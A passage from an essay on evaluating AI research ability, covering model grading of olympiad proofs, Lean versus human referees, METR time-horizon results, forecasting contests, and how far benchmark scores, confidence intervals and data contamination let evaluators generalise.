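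Ma and colleagues then had models mark the proofs with different amounts of help. The table gives each grader's average error in points and, in brackets, its bias. A positive bias means the grader's marks tended to be too high.

| What the grader received | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem and the proof only | 1.68 (+0.92) | 2.11 (+1.50) | 2.84 (+2.58) |
| Also a reference solution | 1.33 (+0.48) | 1.91 (+1.29) | 2.74 (+2.45) |
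| Also a marking scheme | 1.07 (−0.38) | 1.14 (+0.15) | 1.30 (+0.42) |
| Also both | 0.96 (−0.01) | 1.34 (+0.63) | 1.36 (+0.73) |

Without help, every grader was too generous, and the error can be larger than the score being measured. On problems from the US team selection test, the hardest contest in the set, experts gave the proofs an average of only 1.26 points. A grader that was 1.5 points too generous on those problems would more than double that average.

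A marking scheme helped graders much more than a reference solution did, probably because it specifies how many marks to deduct for each gap. Adding the reference solution to the scheme reduced o3's average error slightly but made the other two graders in the table worse. Some of the schemes' benefit may be artificial, because the experts and the model graders worked from the same schemes, and a flaw in one could have led both to the same wrong mark. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the schemes, and the experts considered about 85% of them reasonable.

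*QEDBench* (2026) found the same score inflation on university-level proofs, with Claude Opus 4.5's average scores up to 0.18 higher than those of human experts. It also examined whether models keep to undergraduate definitions or cite advanced theorems that make an exercise trivial. A course instructor would mark down a proof that relied on such a theorem even if every line was true, so grading has to account for what the solver was allowed to assume.

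### Proofs with planted errors

In October 2026, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues published a harder test in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* They took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted errors in them, such as a lemma used without justification. Each error was meant to reduce the score by a specific number of points under the marking scheme. Two experts independently marked the resulting 48 flawed solutions.

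The study measures agreement with *quadratic weighted kappa*, which is 1 when two sets of marks are identical and about 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. Disagreements are weighted by the square of their size, so a three-point difference counts nine times as much as a one-point difference. The two experts reached 0.76. No model reached 0.70 by ordinary marking, even with the reference solution and marking scheme. Without them, the best model reached 0.53.

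Whether the scores were too high or too low depended on the model. With full information and a majority vote over 16 attempts, Kimi K2.5 scored proofs about 2.2 points too high, Qwen3.5-27B 1.8 too high and Gemini 3 Pro 1.4 too high. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored them 0.6 too low. An evaluator therefore has to measure each grader's bias on proofs that experts have marked, rather than subtract a standard amount to correct for leniency.

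The graders' typical errors were also larger than on ProofBench. This may be partly because Ospanov and colleagues used different models, but planted errors are probably also harder to spot because most of the surrounding text comes from a correct solution. Graders may have similar trouble in research mathematics, where strong models now tend to write long, mostly correct proofs with one hidden gap. However, none of the four graders above is among the leading models of late 2026, and newer ones may do better.

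### When several graders help

Marking a proof repeatedly with the same model improves accuracy only slightly. Repetition removes random variation, but a model that overlooks a gap once will often overlook it again. In Ospanov and colleagues' study, the majority vote over 16 attempts agreed with the experts about 5% better than a single attempt did. ProofGrader, the best grader that Ma and colleagues found, combines several runs of o3 with a marking scheme and reference solution. Its average error was 0.93 points, compared with 0.96 for a single run.

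Ospanov and colleagues got better results with a different procedure. For each possible mark from 0 to 7, their system has a model write the best case for awarding it. The same model then judges how fair each case is, and the system spends more of its attempts on the marks that look most promising or that it has tested least. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with the experts from about 0.46 to 0.63 and Qwen's from about 0.41 to 0.57. DeepSeek, already the best of the four, stayed at 0.66. The procedure needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, so it can't be used to check the proof of a new theorem.

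Unlike repeated model runs, several human referees bring different knowledge to a proof. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that a single assessor found no confirmed error in one of the chapters it covers, but warns that one reading provides little protection against an oversight. In another chapter, the reviewers accepted the main theorems but wanted to see the steps of a calculation that the proof had called "direct".

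A model grader can still be good enough for some jobs. Ma and colleagues used ProofGrader to select the best of 16 proofs for each problem, and the selected proofs averaged 4.14 points out of 7. Proofs selected using the experts' marks averaged 4.62, and those selected by a simple right-or-wrong grader averaged 2.48. A developer could reasonably use ProofGrader to pick out promising proofs. Grading for a public benchmark leaves much less room for error, because each proof must be judged correct or incorrect.

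Reference solutions and marking schemes, which help graders most, are also less useful for research problems. Even if the evaluator has a reference solution, a strong model can take a completely different approach, as ProofCouncil did on the problem about random weights. A marking scheme based on the reference solution would have given that proof few points. For now, it is sensible to have models look for possible gaps and experts decide whether the gaps are real. Experts should also read a random sample of the proofs that the models passed. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) sets a good example by releasing the human verdict and four models' verdicts on each submission, so that others can check how well they agree.

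### Referees or Lean?

In October, GPT-6 Astra's written proofs cost less than $4 per problem, but reading them took far more resources. First Proof's 30 referees met for two days in each of the last two rounds. In June, they spent 60 working days on 39 submissions, or about a day and a half per submission. If a referee's day is worth $500, the reading would have cost about $30,000, over three times the computing cost of all four systems combined.

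With formal proofs, most of the cost is in running the model. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that an AI agent resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems in Lean for a few hundred dollars per problem. Adamczewski and Bloom allow $300 for each of their problems. These problems differ from First Proof's, so the costs aren't directly comparable. But once a Lean proof exists, anyone can recheck it for little more than the price of the computing.

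Referees also have to be available. First Proof published its October results nine days after testing ended, which is fast for mathematics, but its next batch isn't due until January 2027. A model released in November can't take the October test under the same conditions, because the solutions are now public and the referees are no longer grading. When the Ansatz team ran its system on the October problems afterwards, it withheld the published solutions from the system and used a second language model to compare the results with them. The team says these grades are not reviews of the proofs.

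Lean is the better choice when the problem is easy to state with Mathlib's existing definitions and the main question is whether the proof is correct. Its advantage grows with the length of the proof and the number of submissions. A panel of referees could not have read 17 million lines about the Riemann hypothesis or marked thousands of attempts by a model in training.

Written proofs are better than Lean proofs when stating the problem in Lean would itself be a research project, or when partial progress deserves credit. On IMProofBench, GPT-5.4 made at least some progress on 91% of the problems. A test that accepts only complete Lean proofs would have missed the partial progress. People also have to read a proof to judge whether its argument is new, properly credited and useful to other mathematicians.

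An evaluator with enough money can ask a model for both a written paper and a Lean proof of the paper's main theorem. Referees can then leave most of the line-by-line checking to Lean's kernel. They still need to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper and that the paper describes the argument Lean checked, but they can spend the rest of their time on the ideas, the sources and the writing.

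## Judgment and open-ended research

A referee or Lean's kernel can check whether a proof is correct, but only after somebody has decided that the theorem is worth proving. In all the tests described so far, people made that decision and set the budget, which determined when the model had to stop. Researchers make these choices themselves, usually with incomplete evidence and conflicting aims, such as finishing soon and being thorough.

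OpenAI still leaves most judgment and open-ended research to people. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's human staff still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

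### Choosing a problem

No answer key exists for taste in research problems. Before Thomas Bloom picked the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős, he had criticised the use of his full list of Erdős problems as a benchmark. Many of the problems AI had solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. Adamczewski and Bloom call the new selection "very personal and subjective". Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets (sets of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum), partly because Bloom is fond of them. Another expert would have chosen differently, and it's hard to say what would make either list wrong.

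One part of problem choice, deciding how to divide a budget among problems, is easier to measure. Epoch AI allowed up to $300 for each conjecture, so a model never had to make that decision. GPT-6 Astra eventually resolved five conjectures, and its cheapest successful attempts at them cost about $1,600 in total. The official run had a budget of $20,400 and resolved two. An evaluator could give the model the $20,400 as a single sum, let it decide which problems to try and when to give up on each, and still use Lean to check the proofs.

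A test with a shared budget would reward a model for judging which problems are ready to be solved, but it wouldn't show whether the model could think of a problem that belongs on the list. For FrontierMath's open problems, people turn each open question into something a program can check. Daniel Litt, who helped select the problems, writes in Epoch AI's *Editorial Board Commentary* that this step involves interesting mathematics in itself.

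### Lemmas, definitions and new methods

Finding the right lemma, or intermediate result, can be harder than proving it. Hagedorn's proof about primes of the form x² + 5y² depends on the pairs (a, b) for which a − ub is a multiple of the prime p, where u is chosen so that u² + 5 is also a multiple of p. Given these pairs, it takes one line to show that a² + 5b² is a multiple of p. Replacing a with ub changes the expression only by a multiple of p and gives (u² + 5)b², which is itself a multiple of p. But nothing in the original question points to these pairs, and checking the finished proof doesn't show whether the solver thought of them or remembered them from a textbook.

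The mathematician Bessis takes this further in *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026). He opens with the geometer Bill Thurston's remark that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. His main example is the theorem he ranks as his own second best. It was easy to state and prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true, and then finding definitions that made it easy to express.

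Bessis never submitted the paper to a journal, but other mathematicians have cited it dozens of times, and its definitions appear in a 700-page book. He later used one of them to settle a well-known conjecture, which did far more for his reputation than the paper did. He thinks he was a better mathematician when he wrote the definitions than when he settled the conjecture, yet writing them would have scored zero on every benchmark described so far.

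A test with hard enough theorems would partly measure this skill, since the definition did eventually produce a checkable result. But a model would get the same score whether it proved a theorem by finding a fruitful new concept or by assembling a long series of tricks that work only once. Bessis's case is also only one kind of mathematics, and he says himself that research isn't always like that.

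In his commentary for Epoch AI, Bloom asks for the missing information, namely whether a model's methods are new or combine existing ideas, whether they solve other problems, and whether they change how people understand an area. He writes that AI had so far filled gaps between things mathematicians already knew, often creatively, but had not extended the boundary of that knowledge. Even so, the May 2026 disproof of the unit distance conjecture gave combinatorialists deep results from class field theory to use elsewhere. That is a good answer to his question about other problems, even though the ingredients were old.

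Bloom warns that the importance of a solution may take years or decades to become clear. Experts can also disagree about how novel a proof is even when they fully understand it, because a famous problem may be solved by a small change that everyone had missed.

### Code that passes its tests

The same difficulty arises in software, where it is less expensive to study. A program can test whether code gives the right output, but a project's maintainers also care whether they can read the code and repair it later. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured the difference between passing tests and meeting maintainers' standards in August 2025. Its *Research Update* (2025) describes 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Each task had taken a human maintainer between 20 minutes and four hours. One was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text while treating a compound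 emoji as a single character.

The maintainers had written tests for their own solutions. METR ran these tests on code by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which couldn't see them, and the code passed 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points. METR's researchers then read 15 of the submissions and judged that a maintainer couldn't add any of them to the project without further work.

Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three broke formatting or similar rules. In one, the main function was still wrong or incomplete, which the tests were meant to catch. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix one of these four, while the original maintainers had averaged 1.3 hours per task. The model's work was therefore useful, and a verdict of zero out of 15 is about as misleading as a score of 38%, which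 leaves out the faults.

METR's reviewers were not the projects' maintainers, and both projects have stricter standards than most software. Newer models certainly score above zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete about half of METR's standard tasks that take a skilled person an hour, and by November 2026 the best public models could do the same for tasks of up to 27 hours. The finding that the tests did not measure the quality of documentation still holds.

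A later result suggests a smaller gap. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short news summary from April, reports that maintainers rejected half of the submissions that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a popular coding benchmark, because of poor code quality and broken conventions. In August 2025 the best models scored 70 to 75% on a version of SWE-bench, and rejecting half of their passing submissions would have lowered that to about 36%. But maintainers reject human work too. To know how much of the gap is due to the models, an evaluator would need to mix the original human solutions, unlabeled, into the same set of submissions and see how many the maintainers reject.

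### METR's report of November 2026

METR's main measure is a model's *time horizon*, the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it doubles about every 3.6 months. The 27-hour figure comes from new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

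METR also added tasks that need judgment. In one, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none useful. Designing an evaluation is closer to choosing a research problem than anything in the mathematics benchmarks. The designer has to decide which ability is worth measuring, what would count as evidence of it, and how a model might score well without having it. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. No program can check a philosophical argument, so the scorer has to decide which premises to believe.

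The models are improving at this work. METR rated the evaluation designs of newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while those from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". But nobody could fit a reliable trend to METR's tasks of this kind, because there are few of them and, as Faisal (2026) points out in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates.

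Training probably explains some of the difference. Developers improve models by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and a reward strengthens whatever worked. This is easiest when a program can assign the reward, and much harder when success is vague or takes years to confirm, as with a new research direction. Developers can therefore train models most easily on the same kind of work that evaluators can most easily mark.

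Internal OpenAI figures published the same week complicate this explanation. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of training-run checks but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model. Watching a training run seems to need judgment about what looks wrong, whereas a program can at least test inference code for speed and correct output. If checkability were all that mattered, we would expect the agents to do better on the inference tasks.

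Even so, agents did worse on real work than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from METR's chart. The estimates are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. By Naam's figures, which Faisal quotes, the real lengths are about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google.

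Naam is an investor, and his comparison is inexact because he derives the METR figures from other benchmark scores and because employees choose which tasks to give an agent. The 16 minutes and OpenAI's 46% on tasks of two to four hours can both be true if success falls slowly as tasks get longer. Agents would then also have to fail a fair number of short tasks, for reasons that have little to do with length.

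### Scoring work that has no key

An evaluator could score a research proposal with a detailed *rubric*, similar to the marking scheme for a proof. METR used a short one for software, with five yes-or-no questions. For a proposal, judges might check whether it specifies what result would prove the idea wrong, whether someone has already tried the idea, and whether the budget is realistic. Judges find such questions easier to answer consistently than "is this any good?", and a model grader can help answer them.

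A rubric works best when its writer already knows what good work looks like, as a software maintainer does. It can't list the merits of an idea that nobody has had yet, and it can penalise a sound decision to break a convention. METR thinks it possible, though somewhat unlikely, that some standards for documentation and code quality will matter less when AI maintains the code. In such cases the judge has to weigh readability against speed, but the rubric sets their relative weight in advance.

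Experts can also judge proposals as a whole, but their standards shift. Schipper (2026), in *Eight reports, one bar*, describes judging eight entries in an AI safety competition in September, with 20 to 30 minutes suggested for each. He suspected he would treat the seventh report differently from the first, so he wrote down his criteria in advance and used a script to track his marks. The script showed that his standard dropped by three quarters of a level. This is only one judge and eight reports, but he took more care than most judges do.

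Blind comparison avoids some of this drift. The judge sees two proposals in random order, one from a person and one from a model, and picks the better one without knowing which is which. If the judge's standards slip during the evening, they slip for both proposals. But each comparison gives very little information. If judges truly prefer the model's proposal 60% of the time, an evaluator needs about 200 comparisons to have a good chance of distinguishing this from an even split. At Schipper's suggested pace, that would take between 130 and 200 hours of reading.

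Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, suggests testing models through the systems people already use to judge one another's work. A model could try to win a best-paper award at a machine-learning conference, publish a law review article or win a short-story contest. The evaluator would get experienced judges and human competitors without recruiting either. But those judges are usually volunteers, and a journal that receives thousands of machine-written articles may reasonably refuse to take part.

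A stronger sign of quality is that other researchers use the work. A maintainer who merges code has to maintain it afterwards, and Bessis's definitions were adopted because people needed them. Long-term use is also hard to fake. But use depends on fame and fashion as well as merit, and a result announced by a large AI company will get more attention than the same result from a student. A fair test would give researchers a mix of unattributed human and machine ideas and record which ones they were still working on a year later.

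That still requires waiting, and models change faster than research does. An evaluator who waits five years for a verdict will learn very little from it about the models in use by then.

### Forecasts and the judgments that never resolve

Forecasting shortens the wait by asking about events with a set date. A forecaster has to decide which reports to trust, how much weight to give past cases and when more reading would no longer help. They then state a probability, which can be checked against the outcome in a few weeks or months. The answers can't leak because they don't exist at the time of the test.

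A single outcome can't show whether a forecast of 80% was sensible, so evaluators use many questions and a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities. One such rule charges a penalty equal to the square of the forecast's distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% costs 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q but reports r. Their expected penalty is

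q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term is the same whatever they report, and the first is smallest when r equals q, so exaggerating or hedging loses points on average. Exact-answer tests are designed to make guessing useless, whereas this rule gives guesses credit in proportion to how good they are.

AI has caught up quickly on this measure. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was about as small in spring 2026, but it had been 20 points a year earlier.

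This is the best evidence that current models can weigh uncertain evidence about as well as skilled people, at least when someone else has written the question. Writing a good question also takes judgment, because the writer has to choose an event that matters and a date by which there will be little room for argument about whether it happened.

Some judgments never become checkable in this way, however long people wait. A laboratory that chooses one project over another learns how the chosen project went, but never what the other would have produced. It could repeatedly choose at random between two projects that look equally promising and see whether a model's forecasts were right on average, but few laboratories could risk doing that with their most important decisions. Warnings are similarly hard to check, because acting on one may prevent the event it predicted.

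Later events also can't settle how to weigh conflicting aims. A forecaster can estimate how many months a safety check would delay a product and how likely it is to find a fault, but no outcome will show how many months of delay a given reduction in risk is worth.

### Giving up one of four properties

In May 2026, Burnham argued more broadly that new tests must give up at least one of four properties of the classic reasoning benchmark. Such a benchmark uses only text, sets tasks that take an expert a few hours at most, is easy to grade, and contains problems on which human experts still beat AI. He considers this design obsolete because models have saturated most tests that follow it.

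Test designers can sometimes drop the text-only requirement with little effort. Burnham's team laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, labelled them and asked models to find the step in the manual where each part first appears. The best models scored about 40%. If designers instead drop the requirement that humans outperform models, they can use unsolved problems like those in FrontierMath, or optimisation tasks on which a model can keep improving after it passes the best human result.

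In MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR, models work alone for weeks to rebuild existing programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. In July 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported a best score of 56%, so these longer tasks left models room to improve. But the original program determines what the copy should do, so the benchmark tests persistence and organisation, not judgment about whether a program is worth writing or which features to leave out.

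Measuring human performance on long tasks is also expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers 50 tasks of 32 hours each, with two specialists attempting every task. Those 3,200 hours of work could easily cost more than a million dollars.

Unlike MirrorCode, METR's evaluation-design task requires the model to choose a question, but this makes grading harder. METR's researchers have to read every new design and apply the same standard from one year to the next, but Schipper couldn't keep a standard consistent for two days. The results fit Burnham's argument, because models that could do days of checkable work produced nothing that METR wanted to use.

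So Burnham's advice is sound for finding tests that models haven't saturated, but only one of his four options reliably tests the abilities discussed here. Games are a partial exception. In EBR-bench, another Epoch AI benchmark, models repeatedly play the board game Earthborne Rangers, which requires decisions under uncertainty, and the benchmark measures whether they improve from one game to the next. In July, Epoch AI saw little evidence that models learned from experience.

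A new test does not always have to give up one of the four classic properties. Burnham mentions that some models suggest walking when asked how to get to a nearby car wash to have a car cleaned. A set of such questions would have all four properties. He thinks such questions are getting harder to find and matter little in practice, because a model would probably notice the mistake during a real task.

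### Whether checkable ability predicts the rest

The gap would matter less if the models that do best on checkable tasks also had the best judgment. An evaluator could then use cheap, checkable tasks in place of expensive tests of judgment. Some evidence supports this. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* reports that the logarithm of METR's time horizon was highly correlated with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, until METR's original tasks became too easy. The two measures use different tasks, so both seem to reflect something general.

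However, both rely mostly on work that a program can mark, so their agreement is weak evidence about work that a program can't mark. The improvement in evaluation design is more relevant because it happened in the same year that time horizons grew so fast. But any two abilities that improve over time will look correlated, whether or not one predicts the other. It would be better to compare models released at about the same time and see whether those with higher scores on checkable tasks also show better judgment.

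Even among checkable fields, the model that leads in one may not lead in another. Epoch AI's *AI in math* gives GPT-6 Astra 170 on its mathematics index, but in software it gives Claude Fable 5.1 167 and GPT-6 Astra 164. Someone who used the mathematics results to choose a model for software would have picked the weaker one. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* warns that the faster progress it found was concentrated in programming and mathematics and may not extend to work that is harder to verify.

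Checkability also may not be what separates strong performance from weak. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* tested several simple explanations for where AI does best, using records of models working on METR's tasks, and found little or no support for any of them. Its author attributes this mostly to the data and the method. Still, an evaluator can't assume two tasks will give similar results just because a program can mark both.

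For now, the evidence supports using checkable scores to rank models roughly. The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* notes that if one model outscores another on a benchmark, it is probably better at the underlying skill, but the size of the difference doesn't show how much better. A rise from 80% to 90% on a mathematics test could accompany a large improvement in research judgment or almost none.

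Inconsistent judges make the correlation itself hard to measure. The *reliability* of a set of marks is the correlation between two independent markings of the same work. If the true correlation between two abilities is ρ, and the reliabilities of their measurements are r₁ and r₂, the correlation an evaluator can expect to observe is

ρ × √(r₁ × r₂).

If the true correlation were 0.9, the checkable test had a reliability of 0.9 and a single expert's marks had a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation would be only about 0.6. Unreliable marking may therefore partly explain why the correlation between answers and proofs on IMProofBench is only 0.51. Averaging the independent marks of four experts would raise the observed correlation in this example to about 0.76, but would take four times as much expert time.

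## What a score allows an evaluator to claim

GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 and 3% on FrontierMath Erdős. Both tests consist of research-level mathematics and both scores are correct, so neither score measures how well the model does research mathematics in general. An evaluator can still make a useful claim from each score by stating the conditions that produced it.

### From a result to a claim

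The mathematician Terence Tao gives a template for such claims in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026). In rough paraphrase, *some* AI tools, at *some* expense and with *some* level of human supervision, will be able to do *some* research-level tasks in *some* fields, with *some* success rate and at *some* level of quality. Each "some" is a blank to fill in, and two people who disagree about whether AI can do mathematical research may just have filled in the blanks differently.

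For a benchmark score, the evaluator can fill them in from the test's own rules:

| What to state | FrontierMath Tier 4 | FrontierMath Erdős |
|---|---|---|
| System | GPT-6 Astra | A pre-release GPT-6 Astra in Epoch AI's agent software |
| Tools | Python, in runs of up to 30 seconds | Lean, Python, mathematical software and an offline library of papers |
| Budget | Up to a million tokens per problem | $300 and 72 hours per conjecture |
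| Attempts | Best result across effort settings | One per conjecture |
| Items | 41 private problems with known answers | 68 open conjectures that Thomas Bloom chose |
| Marking rule | The answer matches the key | Lean accepts a proof or disproof |
| Result | 40 of 41 | 2 of 68 |

An evaluator can claim only what the score column records. For example, an evaluator can say that GPT-6 Astra, at its best effort setting with Python and up to a million tokens per problem, gave the stored answer to 40 of 41 private problems. The evaluator can't say whether the model proved those answers, because the checker only compared answers. For the Erdős result, an evaluator can make claims about proofs, but not about whether anyone learned much from them.

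Leaving out any row can mislead readers. The system includes the *harness*, the software that connects a model to a test. On ARC-AGI-3, where a model has to figure out how unfamiliar environments work, the test's organisers measured OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 63% with their standard harness and 99% with a new adapter. OpenAI published 99.9% and explained in a footnote that its harness changes two settings.

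The number of attempts matters as much. Epoch AI recorded 38% on Tier 4 both for GPT-5.4 Pro and for the ordinary GPT-5.4 given ten tries at each problem, with credit for any success. Reporting the best score from several effort settings has a similar but smaller effect. On 41 problems, picking the highest-scoring of several similar runs can easily add a problem or two by luck.

Even a stated budget can be wrong. In the Erdős test, Epoch AI had underestimated GPT-6 Astra's prices, so the model's budget tool still showed about $140 available when the model had actually spent $300. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that a model shown its true budget might have paced itself differently.

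### Success and failure are unequal evidence

If Lean accepts a system's proof of the right statement, that shows the system can produce one, even if later attempts fail. A match with an answer key is weaker evidence, because the model may have guessed. One success doesn't show that the system is reliable. GPT-6 Astra proved Problem 548 in one of three attempts, so an evaluator can claim that the model can prove this conjecture, but not that it usually does.

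Failures are much harder to interpret. All 66 of the model's unsuccessful attempts in the official run reached the spending limit, yet the model solved three of those conjectures when it could spend more. The cheapest solutions cost $363, $405 and $617. The model may also have had a good argument that it couldn't formalise, or it may have misread the instructions, and some items may be impossible.

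Repeating the attempt helps less than one might expect. Epoch AI made about three further attempts with GPT-6 Astra on each of 56 other conjectures, and all of them failed. If the model could solve a conjecture in one of every five attempts, three attempts would still all fail about half the time. An evaluator can therefore claim that the model did not solve a conjecture in three attempts, but not that it cannot solve it.

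### Three meanings of "superhuman"

People use "superhuman" for at least three kinds of result, which need different evidence.

| Meaning | What the evaluator needs | Formats that can support it |
|---|---|---|
| Faster or cheaper than experts | Time or cost for people and for the system, at the same standard | Any, if people have done the same work |
| Better than experts on the same items | Scores for experts who attempted those items with similar time and tools | Any with a consistent marking rule |
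| Beyond anything humans have solved | A verified solution to an open problem | Constructions, formal proofs, and written proofs that experts accept |

Speed is often the easiest claim to support. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A human project that started in 2024 was funded for five years to do only part of that task.

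Cost is easier to get wrong, because the evaluator has to include failed attempts. GPT-6 Astra's two official Erdős solutions, results worth a paper in a good journal, cost $218 and $247, not counting the money spent on the other 66 conjectures. With that spending included, Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000. After the later attempts, the total for the five solutions was more than $220,000, or more than $44,000 each.

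To show that a model is better than experts, the evaluator needs experts to take the same test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, includes 322 virology questions that give credit only for selecting every true statement and no false ones. A group of 36 virologists averaged 22.1%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8%. However, on 108 questions about fixing faulty laboratory procedures, the model scored 41.4%, while a scientist at the 80th percentile of a group of 19 scored 54%. The evaluator can therefore claim that the model beat the virologists' average on one set of questions, but not that it is better than experts at biology.

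FrontierMath's answer key doesn't provide this kind of comparison. Each author could answer their own problem, so mathematicians as a group would score close to 100%. Probably no single mathematician could answer 40 of the 41 Tier 4 problems, because they come from so many fields. That breadth would be an advantage for the model, but an evaluator should test individual mathematicians on the problems before claiming it.

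A test with known answers can't show on its own that a model has gone beyond what humans have solved, because somebody solved every item first. Solving an open problem can show this, and the solution is more impressive if people had tried hard to find one. Mathematicians spent decades improving the bounds for Erdős's Problem 1, which dates from 1931, but perhaps nobody has spent more than an afternoon on a more obscure problem.

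This kind of claim also covers only one problem at a time. GPT-6 Astra settled a question that people had been unable to answer for 95 years, but failed on most of the other questions in the same test.

### How much 41 or 68 items can show

If the evaluator wants to make a claim about open problems like the 68 Bloom chose, and not only about those 68, the list is a sample and the score is an estimate. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with the result.

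For two successes in 68, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is the success rate at which a model would get two or more successes only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is the rate at which it would get two or fewer only 2.5% of the time. With no successes, the lower end is zero. A model with success rate p fails on all 68 with probability (1 − p)⁶⁸, and setting this to 0.025 gives an upper end of 5.3%.

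| Result | Score | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Erdős | 2 of 68 (3%) | 0.4% to 10% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Erdős | 0 of 68 (0%) | 0% to 5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Tier 4 | 40 of 41 (98%) | 87% to 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Tier 4 | 36 of 41 (88%) | 74% to 96% |

A score of 40 out of 41 on Tier 4 doesn't establish a true solve rate above 90%, because a model that solves 90% of such problems would score at least that high about 7% of the time.

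When two models take the same test, only the items that one solves and the other misses help show which is better. Suppose GPT-6 Astra solved every Tier 4 problem that Claude Fable 5.1 solved and four more. If two equally good models differed on four problems, one of them would solve all four one time in eight. On the Erdős problems, GPT-6 Astra solved two that Claude Fable 5.1 missed, and equally good models that differed on two problems would split them 2–0 half the time. The repeat attempts on those two conjectures are better evidence of a difference. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all ten of its attempts, so a model of equal ability would have been very unlikely to fail on both.

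If the claim is only about Bloom's 68 conjectures, these intervals don't apply, and the remaining uncertainty is how much the score would change in a second run. It would probably change little, because all ten successes on those two conjectures cost less than $300 and every success on the other three cost more. The 3% is therefore fairly stable for this list, but it is a very uncertain estimate for any other problems. Bloom also chose the conjectures by taste rather than at random, and no interval accounts for that.

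The calculation also assumes that success on one item is independent of success on another. One new insight could conceivably settle all seven conjectures about Sidon sets and raise the score by ten percentage points, though Adamczewski and Bloom would be very surprised if it did. A proof of one Hadwiger–Nelson conjecture would settle all three and raise the score by four percentage points.

Related items widen the intervals because they supply less information than the same number of unrelated ones. If n items come in groups of m, and results within a group have correlation ρ, they are worth about

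n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent items. With groups of four and a correlation of 0.3, the 68 conjectures would be worth about 36, and a score of zero would allow a true rate of about 10% instead of 5%. Nobody can estimate the correlation well from a handful of successes. But an evaluator can at least list the related items and recalculate the score with each group counted once.

### Who has seen the problems

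None of these intervals allow for a developer who has seen the answers. Besides its share of Tier 4, OpenAI has all 290 of the original problems in Tiers 1–3 of FrontierMath, which it funded, and the solutions to 237 of them. For GPT-5.4 Pro, Epoch AI compared the problems whose solutions OpenAI has with the rest:

| | OpenAI has the solutions | Epoch AI holds them back |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
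| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

The model did better on OpenAI's share of the Tiers 1–3 problems than on the rest, but much worse on OpenAI's share of Tier 4. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. The Tier 4 difference is harder to attribute to chance, because one that large would arise about 7% of the time if the two groups of problems were equally hard and access made no difference. It is also the opposite of what we would expect if OpenAI had trained on the answers.

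The comparison is reassuring about Tier 4 but leaves a lot of uncertainty about Tiers 1–3. With only 53 held-back solutions, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 5 points in favour of the held-back group to 25 points in favour of the other. An advantage of 15 or 20 points for the other group could easily have gone unnoticed. Holding back only the solutions also protects less than holding back the problems, since a company that has the problems could work out the answers itself.

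A better check would include models from companies without access to the problems. If everyone's models do worse on the same group of problems, that group is probably just harder. If only OpenAI's models do unusually well on the problems it holds, access is the more likely explanation.

### Tao's criticisms of announced results

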